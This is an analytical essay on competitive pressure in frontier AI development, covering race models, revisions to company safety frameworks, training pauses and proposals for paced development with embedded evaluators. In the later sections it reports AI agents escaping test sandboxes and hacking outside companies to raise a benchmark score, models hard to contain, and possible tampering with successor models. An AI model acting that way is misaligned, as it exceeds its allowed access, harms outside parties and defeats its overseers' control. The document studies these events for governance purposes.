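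Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also conclude that more firms mean more danger, but for a different reason. Each firm divides limited resources, such as computing power, between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and the risk of doom is higher.

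Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of competing firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, extra resources may make development safer when there are only a few firms, because those firms spend some of them on safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain. A government project that put safety ahead of speed could also make private firms more cautious, as could a single firm that convincingly committed to going slower.

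Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more doubtful about the value of one company's restraint. Gan models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximize their joint profits would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. One company that adopted the slower pace alone would achieve much less. If one of the three slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down only if the prize for winning is more than three times what every company keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up.

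Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and adjusts the model until racing companies behave as assumed, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model is more useful for separating two forces. Each company counts only a third of the danger it creates (the externality), and each gains by arriving before the others (the prize race). In the model, removing the prize race lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. Keeping the race but making companies count all the danger from their own research lowers it to 33%. The two forces multiply each other, so it makes little sense to ask which one causes most of the risk.

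Gan's most unexpected result is that if every company published its advances immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. This is a limiting case rather than a recommendation, because real publication is late and incomplete, and foreign competitors can read it too.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of Bueno de Mesquita's co-authors, assumes that the developer with the fewest restrictions on its technology determines the chance of catastrophe for everyone. A single developer is fairly safe, two rivals are the worst case, and each additional competitor reduces recklessness because a slightly stronger product makes less difference to who wins. That difference is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers, which falls from 0.25 with two developers to 0.16 with five and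 0.09 with ten. The result holds only if the prize is fairly small compared with the loss from a catastrophe.

The disagreement therefore comes largely from different assumptions about how each firm contributes to the total risk. If every laboratory is a separate source of accidents, or if more firms means less spending on safety, fewer firms are safer. If only the most reckless firm matters, many firms may be safer than two, although in Polborn's model each new entrant could also turn out to be the most reckless one. The answer may vary with the hazard. With theft, for example, every company adds a risk, because a stolen model is dangerous whichever company lost it.

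### Whether a shared disaster deters anyone

Even a large danger may not stop the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that once the market is large enough, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

In a made-up example, five firms are racing to build AGI. Success is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others, but there is a 20% chance of a disaster in which every firm loses 100. Building AGI is a bad bet even for a firm certain to win the race, since 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. But a firm that drops out still expects to lose 20 if the other four carry on and the risk stays the same. Staying in gives it a one-in-five chance of the prize, worth 1.6 after allowing for the disaster, so all five firms keep racing even though none of them would build AGI if it were the only one.

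Making the disaster a thousand times worse does not change the firm's decision, because the loss is the same whether it stays or leaves. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that players deploy as if the risk did not exist, however large the catastrophe.

The example depends on the assumption that one firm's restraint makes no difference to the risk. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop this assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research progresses at a steady rate below their top speed. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, so a leader that pauses reduces the danger, at least until its rival catches up. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

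The outcome depends on how the risk compares with two limits, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The lower limit reflects what the firms gain when both race. The upper limit reflects what a firm gains by advancing when its rival will race regardless.

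When the risk is below the lower limit, firms that start level with safety will not keep pace with it indefinitely. Above the upper limit, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety is. Between the limits, either can last, as in a stag hunt. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. In the paper's example, the risk is 0.9, and a leader that slows down for a rival that never does so earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing, which is enough to keep the race going.

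In this model, faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because companies gain less by getting ahead of that research. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain when the risk is in the middle range. If companies see only one another's released products, a company can build a lead in private before its rival reacts, and at some levels of risk pacing lasts only if the rival reacts quickly. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators from an independent organization such as METR could help rivals react sooner.

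This result is compatible with the 2013 one, though they seem opposed, because developers use information differently in the two models. In the 2013 model, teams choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other, so they can use knowledge of who is strong only to decide when to gamble. In the newer model, a firm can speed up when it sees its rival do so, and the prospect of that response deters the rival.

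Even then, observation does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can stop for good but whose rival may be a fanatic who never will. If trust is low, everyone races until disaster. If it is high, two rational firms almost always stop. At intermediate levels, both outcomes are possible, and faster detection can at first make matters worse, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped can wait and see, and if both wait, neither stops. This problem disappears when detection is very fast.

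### Releasing too early or too late

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies the release of a product rather than its development. Two firms can each release an AI system now, or test it first and release it later. The system might be unsafe and could cause a catastrophe, in which case the firm would pay for only part of the damage. Testing gives an imperfect warning of this danger, and only release reveals for certain whether the system is safe. The first firm to release gets a larger share of the market.

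Competition can cause a race to the bottom, in which both firms release immediately even though they would jointly earn more by waiting. This is more likely when the first mover's advantage is large and when the two systems are similar. Similarity matters because an early lead is most valuable if both systems turn out to be safe, and similar systems are more likely to both be safe. Sometimes it would be stable for both firms to wait or for both to release, and they release only because each fears missing out.

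Competition can also make firms wait too long to release. If tests are unreliable and the systems are alike, each firm would prefer that the other go first and reveal whether the technology is safe. Fewer firms then enter than would maximize their joint profits. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, the market moves from premature release to excessive waiting, and finally to a point where no firm would release early, with or without competition.

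Choi and colleagues propose dealing with the problem in two steps. The first is to use liability to align the firms' joint interest with society's, which requires firms to pay for the same share of the harm as they receive of the benefit. If customers gain $2 for every $1 of profit, for example, the firm should pay a third of the damage. Full liability would make it too cautious, because it collects only a third of the benefit. The second step is to reduce the temptation to go early through smaller first-mover advantages and more varied technology. Governments may have little control over either, so Choi and colleagues see a case for direct regulation based on risk.

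All of this assumes that a firm can withdraw a product that proves unsafe and so prevent further harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but much less so for a model whose weights anyone can download. Letting a rival experiment first is also a poor strategy if the experiment could end in a disaster for everyone.

### People playing an AI race

Few experiments have tested whether people behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being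 the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, and tied players split it.

The winner, or both players after a tie, might lose all their earnings, and the risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The results supported neither of the preregistered hypotheses. Players facing a 90% risk did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those facing 60%, and players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later.

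The payoffs may explain the first failure. If two players each stick to one choice throughout a race of average length (nine rounds) at a maximum risk of 90%, each can expect 59 units when both are safe and about 7 when both are unsafe. When only one is safe, that player can expect about 5 and the unsafe one about 12. This game and the 60% version are both stag hunts, in which a player's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do. At 10%, being unsafe has the higher expected payoff whatever the other player does. Real players could change course during the race, so the comparison is rough.

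The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but the result was barely significant and lost significance when the researchers left out first-round choices. Being ahead did not have this effect on players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves.

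Other experiments need to confirm these patterns, because the researchers found them after the planned tests had failed. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much less risk people would take without one. The experiment tested fear of losing a race, but a player's recklessness could destroy only that player's own winnings. It left out the shared catastrophe and the harm to outsiders that make the AI race worrying.

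### The race to the top

Competition can also raise safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic was founded partly to start a "Race to the Top", in which a company's good practices push its rivals to match them. He writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

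The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma show what this would take. Suppose that recruits and customers leave a firm that hurries for a careful rival, taking some value with them. If that value is more than one point, the careful firm gets more than 1 instead of 0, and the hurrying firm gets less than 3 instead of 4. Care is then the better choice whatever the rival does. Once both firms are careful, recruits and customers have no need to move, but the threat of losing them still discourages each firm from hurrying.

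For competition to raise safety, however, outsiders have to be able to see a company's safety practices and care about them. An engineer choosing between job offers can read a published safety policy but can't easily tell how thoroughly either company tests the models it uses internally. Companies might therefore compete only to look careful. Amodei's only evidence that recruits influence companies' safety practices is his own experience, and he has an obvious interest in a theory that justifies his company.

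He also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the field. He calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and now wants legislation as well.

Market pressure for safety is strongest where the customer suffers from the fault. A business won't keep paying for a model that deletes its files, so developers have a commercial reason to prevent this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues on these grounds that firms in fierce competition should invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident while neglecting catastrophic risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds weaker incentives where harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace, and limited evidence on how well developers' voluntary measures work in the long run. Competition could therefore improve reliability while weakening protection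 against catastrophic risk, even within one company.

### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield listed the conditions for cooperation between developers in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when two of them worked at OpenAI. Developers are more likely to cooperate on safety if:

- they trust one another to do so;
- they gain a lot when everyone cooperates;
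- they lose little by cooperating when others don't;
- they gain little by taking advantage of others' caution;
- they lose a lot when nobody cooperates.

Trust corresponds to the probability p in the stag hunt, and the other four conditions correspond to the four payoffs in the table. Changing any of them can help, but some changes help more than others. In the stag hunt, raising the payoff of a careful firm with a careless rival from 0 to 0.5 lowers how confident the firm must be that its rival will be careful, from a half to a third. The same change doesn't help in the dilemma, because hurrying still pays better. Cutting the reward for hurrying alone from 4 to 2 turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, and binding rules can do this with a fine.

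The three authors recommended joint research on safety, more outside oversight and rewards for meeting standards. They also wanted to correct the belief that one AI developer's gain must be another's loss. Correcting it would help only if the companies are in a stag hunt but think they are in a prisoner's dilemma. In that case they will race for no good reason, and persuading them of their mistake would be about the easiest safety measure available.

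## What competition has done to companies' safety commitments

Frontier developers make most of their promises about dangerous models in safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). California law now requires large developers to publish one.

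Many of the promises were unilateral commitments, in which a company agrees to take a precaution whatever its rivals do. Competition makes such a commitment harder to keep because the company bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit. If Anthropic delayed a model for extra safety tests and lost 5% of one quarter's sales to rivals, the delay would cost it about $850 million at its recent revenue. The lower risk of a catastrophe would benefit everyone, including the rivals that gained the sales. If those rivals were less careful than Anthropic, the delay might not lower the risk much.

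The company writes its own safety framework, decides whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and can amend the framework when it likes. The versions are public, so anyone can see how the promises have changed.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's first framework allowed the company to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower, and to continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower, according to a summary in the online discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*. In April 2025 OpenAI published a second version with a new condition. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI said, "we may adjust our requirements".

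The full text, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is more restrictive than that phrase. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has done this. It may then lower its safeguards for the capability concerned, but only if it:

- judges that this does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to prove it.

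The first condition is weaker than it looks, because if anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, a second unprotected model adds comparatively little to the total risk. The third condition, which OpenAI included "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", does limit how far safeguards can fall, but it lets the most careless developer set that limit for everyone else. For example, if OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 3, OpenAI could drop to 4, and so could any other company with the same clause. If the rival later dropped to 2, they could all drop to 3.

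A less conspicuous passage lets rivals influence ordinary releases too. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, advises OpenAI's leaders on whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Among other things, it must consider "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from dangerous models that other companies have already released. OpenAI doesn't have to announce this publicly or prove that it remains the more careful company.

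Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the competitor clause as soon as it appeared. Critics also disliked changes with no obvious connection to competitors. OpenAI stopped treating persuasion, such as changing people's political views, as one of the dangers it had to test for. It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay comparing the two versions, criticizes the company for dropping "unknown unknowns" as a category of threat. Running fewer tests may help a company release models faster, but that alone does not show that OpenAI dropped tests because of its rivals.

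Google DeepMind had already made its own framework conditional, warning in the February 2025 version that it might adopt the protocols only if other developers across the field adopted similar ones. This condition is broader than OpenAI's clause because it does not depend on a rival releasing anything dangerous.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's commitment was the strongest of the three, and its revision was the most controversial. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May of that year, opened with a promise not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy grouped those safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, included security strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing a model. Anthropic promised that "we will pause training" if a model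 in training became capable enough to need that security before the security was ready.

A footnote in Anthropic's safety policy already allowed that the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. The footnote probably predates OpenAI's clause, since the only change Anthropic listed for May 2025 concerned a different footnote.

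In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. About the more ambitious industry-wide measures, Anthropic wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The promise to delay now depends on the state of the competition:

| Situation | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
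|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Match or exceed the rivals' safeguards, delaying if necessary |
| A close rival is careless | Pause, unless Anthropic uses the footnote to lower the requirement | No promise to delay |

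The new promises to delay cover only what Anthropic calls highly capable models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

Game theory offers some support for this design. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader who knows everyone's capability can take precautions only in proportion to its lead, and the first row of the table follows the same logic. The second row is a promise to be careful if everyone else is, a sensible strategy in a stag hunt. But Anthropic needs "clear evidence" that no competitor is close before the first promise applies, and "strong evidence" about all of its close competitors before the second does, so one secretive laboratory could keep both from applying. The leading companies have also been releasing comparable models within days or weeks of one another, so Anthropic may seldom be far enough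 ahead for the first promise to matter.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported the change as the end of that pledge. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave a personal defense of the revision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). By his account, Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but people had still come to believe that the company was binding itself. One reader on the forum LessWrong replied that it would be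 odd to take a developer's promise to delay "if needed" as meaning "unless other groups are not also delaying".

The footnote supports Karnofsky, at least for the 2025 version. But the executive summary stated the commitment without the exception, so anyone who read only the opening pages would have understood it as unconditional.

Anthropic has since softened the revision slightly. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and by July its *Responsible Scaling Policy* said the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where it had not promised to. But any company is free to pause, and a rival deciding how fast to go cannot rely on a promise to consider pausing.

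### The Pentagon contract

In the same weeks as the revision, Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Defense Department over its refusal to let the department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department stopped using Claude and labeled the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks a few hours later, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

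OpenAI said that it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics replied that its agreement left plenty of room for military use, including surveillance. A company's refusal achieves little if the customer can get much the same product elsewhere. The agreement also came quickly, which suggests that OpenAI and the Pentagon had been talking for some time. If so, the Pentagon could press Anthropic harder because it already had an alternative.

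However, the dispute involved more than ordinary market pressure, because Anthropic faced an official penalty as well as the loss of a contract. An airline that dislikes an engine maker's conditions can buy another engine, but it can't declare the engine maker a security risk. A company without competitors could have faced the same penalty, and a government that depended on a single supplier might have been even more determined to overrule that supplier.

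Some people also rewarded Anthropic for refusing. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days, as the race to the top would predict when the public can easily see what a company has done. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter urging their employers to resist the same pressure. If Google and OpenAI had also refused, the Pentagon would have had much less reason to expect that punishing one company would work.

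### What employees say about the pressure

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 people who worked at frontier developers published a statement about competition called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that the signatories came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller laboratories. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei among them, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. The software developer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatures.

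The signatories of an open letter from frontier lab employees wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and every country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one. Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

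Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) took the statement to mean that no laboratory could slow down alone. The signatories know their companies well, so the statement is good evidence that people inside feel competitive pressure. It is weaker evidence that a company cannot resist that pressure, because the claim is convenient for any company that would rather not slow down, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Before Axios published its report, Altman had also disclosed that OpenAI had paused some of its own training.

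By autumn, the worry had become more specific. On November 24, Axios reported in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

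The employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would remove some of the pressure to release early, but not the pressure to build the next model first. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Its 2026 policy requires its regular risk reports to cover some internal models, including any that carry out large-scale research without human supervision.

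### Pauses, delays and withheld models

In 2026 several companies slowed down or gave something up without any agreement with their rivals. On April 7, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had found security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. The company waited until June to release a safer version. An Anthropic manager said the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

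OpenAI's first pause in training followed an accident in July. Its agents, AI systems that can act on their own for long periods, escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. They were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the pause covered only some aspects of training.

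OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that for two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. The company also began to monitor its riskiest training and tests much more closely, which added about 20% to the cost of the computing it monitored. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI would not pass the monitoring cost on to customers.

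OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. Early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two danger levels in its framework. At this level, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped much of the work on Astra and let the rest continue under security requirements it had only just written. This arguably satisfies the rule, but it shows how much depends on a company's own judgment of which safeguards are enough.

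Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not follow with a pause at first. In mid-August it said that its most capable models did not require one if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) predicted that this difference would put the two companies on separate release schedules just before their expected share sales. Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused, stopping the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

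Anthropic's two statements are compatible, since a company may pause when nothing obliges it to. But they show a practical weakness of promises that depend on what rivals do. Anthropic had committed to matching its competitors' precautions when it had strong evidence of them, yet outsiders learned of its own pause only afterward, so a competitor willing to wait for Anthropic would have had no public announcement to act on.

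OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an enclosed computer system meant to isolate a model. This time it stopped both training and testing its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The company made this claim two months later, without giving a figure, while arguing that all laboratories should accept common limits, so it had a reason to emphasize the loss. The pause probably doesn't explain why OpenAI's revenue stopped growing at around the same time, because pausing training mainly delays future models and is unlikely to reduce sales of existing ones so quickly.

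Moonshot, a Chinese developer, gave up capability instead of time. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This made particular sense for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and strip out safeguards added later. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web. That was a real sacrifice for a company trying to catch up with American rivals. But the previous Kimi model had scored only 33%, so the new one kept more than four-fifths of the improvement and was still a much better tool for attackers.

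These cases refute the claim that no company can slow down at all while others continue. They are weaker evidence about long pauses taken as a precaution. OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's followed incidents in the companies' own systems. Even a selfish company would have good reason to stop and fix an agent that breaks into other businesses, because it can bring lawsuits and frighten customers. The delay of Mythos comes closer to pure precaution, but it lasted about two months, at a time when Anthropic had a model with remarkable hacking abilities and may have felt secure enough to wait.

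### How much of this rivalry explains

Rivalry explains why OpenAI's clause exists, since a company with no competitors would have no use for it. But the clause is only a permission, and the largest changes OpenAI has announced since then are stricter security and more monitoring. OpenAI's stated reasons for no longer tracking persuasion would apply equally to a company without rivals.

Anthropic's revision is harder to explain because the company gave several reasons for it. One was the collective action problem: if careful developers stopped and others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor quotes an executive who similarly told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

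A second reason was that the evidence was less clear than Anthropic had expected when it wrote its policy. The company had planned to rely on tests to show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Without clear evidence, it was difficult to persuade governments or rivals that stricter measures were needed yet.

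Anthropic also blamed politics, saying that Washington had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety rules. The company added that the later requirements were hard to meet. According to a report it cited from the research organization RAND, security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

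Rivalry probably made Anthropic less willing to pause, but it cannot be the whole explanation for why the company weakened its safety promise. Even as the only frontier developer, Anthropic would have had unclear test results and a security standard it could not reach alone. It would still have had to choose between a very long pause and a weaker promise, and it might well have chosen the weaker promise. But its customers would have had nowhere else to go during a pause, and it could not have argued that a more careless developer would take over.

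The wording of Anthropic's new policy supports the view that competition weakened its promise to delay. The company kept the promise for cases in which it is well ahead or its rivals are careful, and dropped it for the case in which a careless rival is close behind. This would be expected of a company worried about losing ground. If Anthropic had wanted only to escape an awkward obligation, it could have deleted the promise altogether. A cynic could reply that it kept the promise only where it was unlikely to have to delay. Convenience and rivalry are hard to separate here, because competition is a large part of what makes a delay inconvenient.

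Some smaller changes seem to reflect ordinary difficulty with definitions more than competition. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that automates research. Under the new wording, a model does not cross the threshold if the overall pace of progress stays constant, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to capture the beginning of dramatic self-improvement and had been difficult to define. The revision makes the threshold harder to reach, which suits a company in a race, but Anthropic did not mention competitors in its explanation.

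Anthropic was responding to what it expected rivals to do. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while careless rivals pressed on, "has not yet arisen". Trust breaks down in a stag hunt when players act on such expectations. Once a company has announced that it won't wait for careless rivals, those rivals have a little more reason to think that it won't wait for them. Because Anthropic published its conditions, a careful rival can at least see what it would have to do to keep Anthropic's promise in force.

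Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, doesn't accept politics as a separate excuse. He told Axios that AI companies had held up any broad and meaningful regulation for years and that "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place". If they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, their rivals would have had to keep them too. This is a fair criticism of the industry, but it is less clear that any single company could have changed the law. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would argue for regulation if it ever used its footnote. In 2026 it reported that the federal government had made little progress on safety. By then, the obligation that was supposed to hold until regulation arrived had already become conditional on what its competitors did.

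## Agreements between rival companies to slow down

A company that promises to be careful only while its rivals are careful has to guess what they are doing, unless the companies all make the promise to one another and can check that everyone keeps it. Since September 2026, the heads of the leading American developers have publicly favored a similar arrangement, called pacing.

### What pacing means

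In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes pacing as building AI at a balanced rate. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Training and research would continue, and progress would "still seem fast".

A pause stops some of that work. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose one for AI developers. Whenever a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop certain research and tell the other developers, who would stop related work too. They would resume once they had adequate safeguards. Such a pause starts with a failed test, whereas pacing would apply all the time. A ban need not end, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants one on the most advanced AI. When a company delays its own work, as OpenAI did when it paused training, other companies can carry on.

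Pacing AI development can be hard to distinguish from pausing it. If every company had to wait three months between training runs, their researchers might well call that a series of pauses. But Amodei still regards stopping or pausing development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states would build AI first.

He also thinks that slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, when people first called for a pause. Models then could not act on their own or deceive anyone very well, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models give researchers plenty to study, and he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That is plausible, but it depends on how companies use the time, since a developer that spent it preparing a bigger training run would be no safer afterward.

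### The essay of September 12

Amodei had changed his mind because of recursive self-improvement and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Though he did not present it as a measured forecast, he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable but no better behaved group of agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

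His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
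3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

On September 12, Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, letting evaluators observe it, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. The presence of evaluators does not slow a company down, so this was not yet an agreement to go slower.

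*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all responded within nine hours of Amodei publishing at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but added that "the details need working through". These statements bound nobody to a speed or a date. Altman made a more concrete concession by announcing that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, though a company can have other reasons to postpone a share sale.

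Since then, the companies have held much of their discussion in public. On September 21, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents. Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Closer coordination raises antitrust questions, and the industry has asked for an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls that request a ruse and proposes its own structure for safety talks.

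### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers mostly examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier in development. A badly behaved model could do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, and outsiders can't learn about those by testing the model alone. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator. Still, the July agents were in a testing environment, not a product, which supports its case.

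Anthropic acted first, announcing a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on September 18. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. In October, Anthropic admitted a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The six team members have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its results and that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

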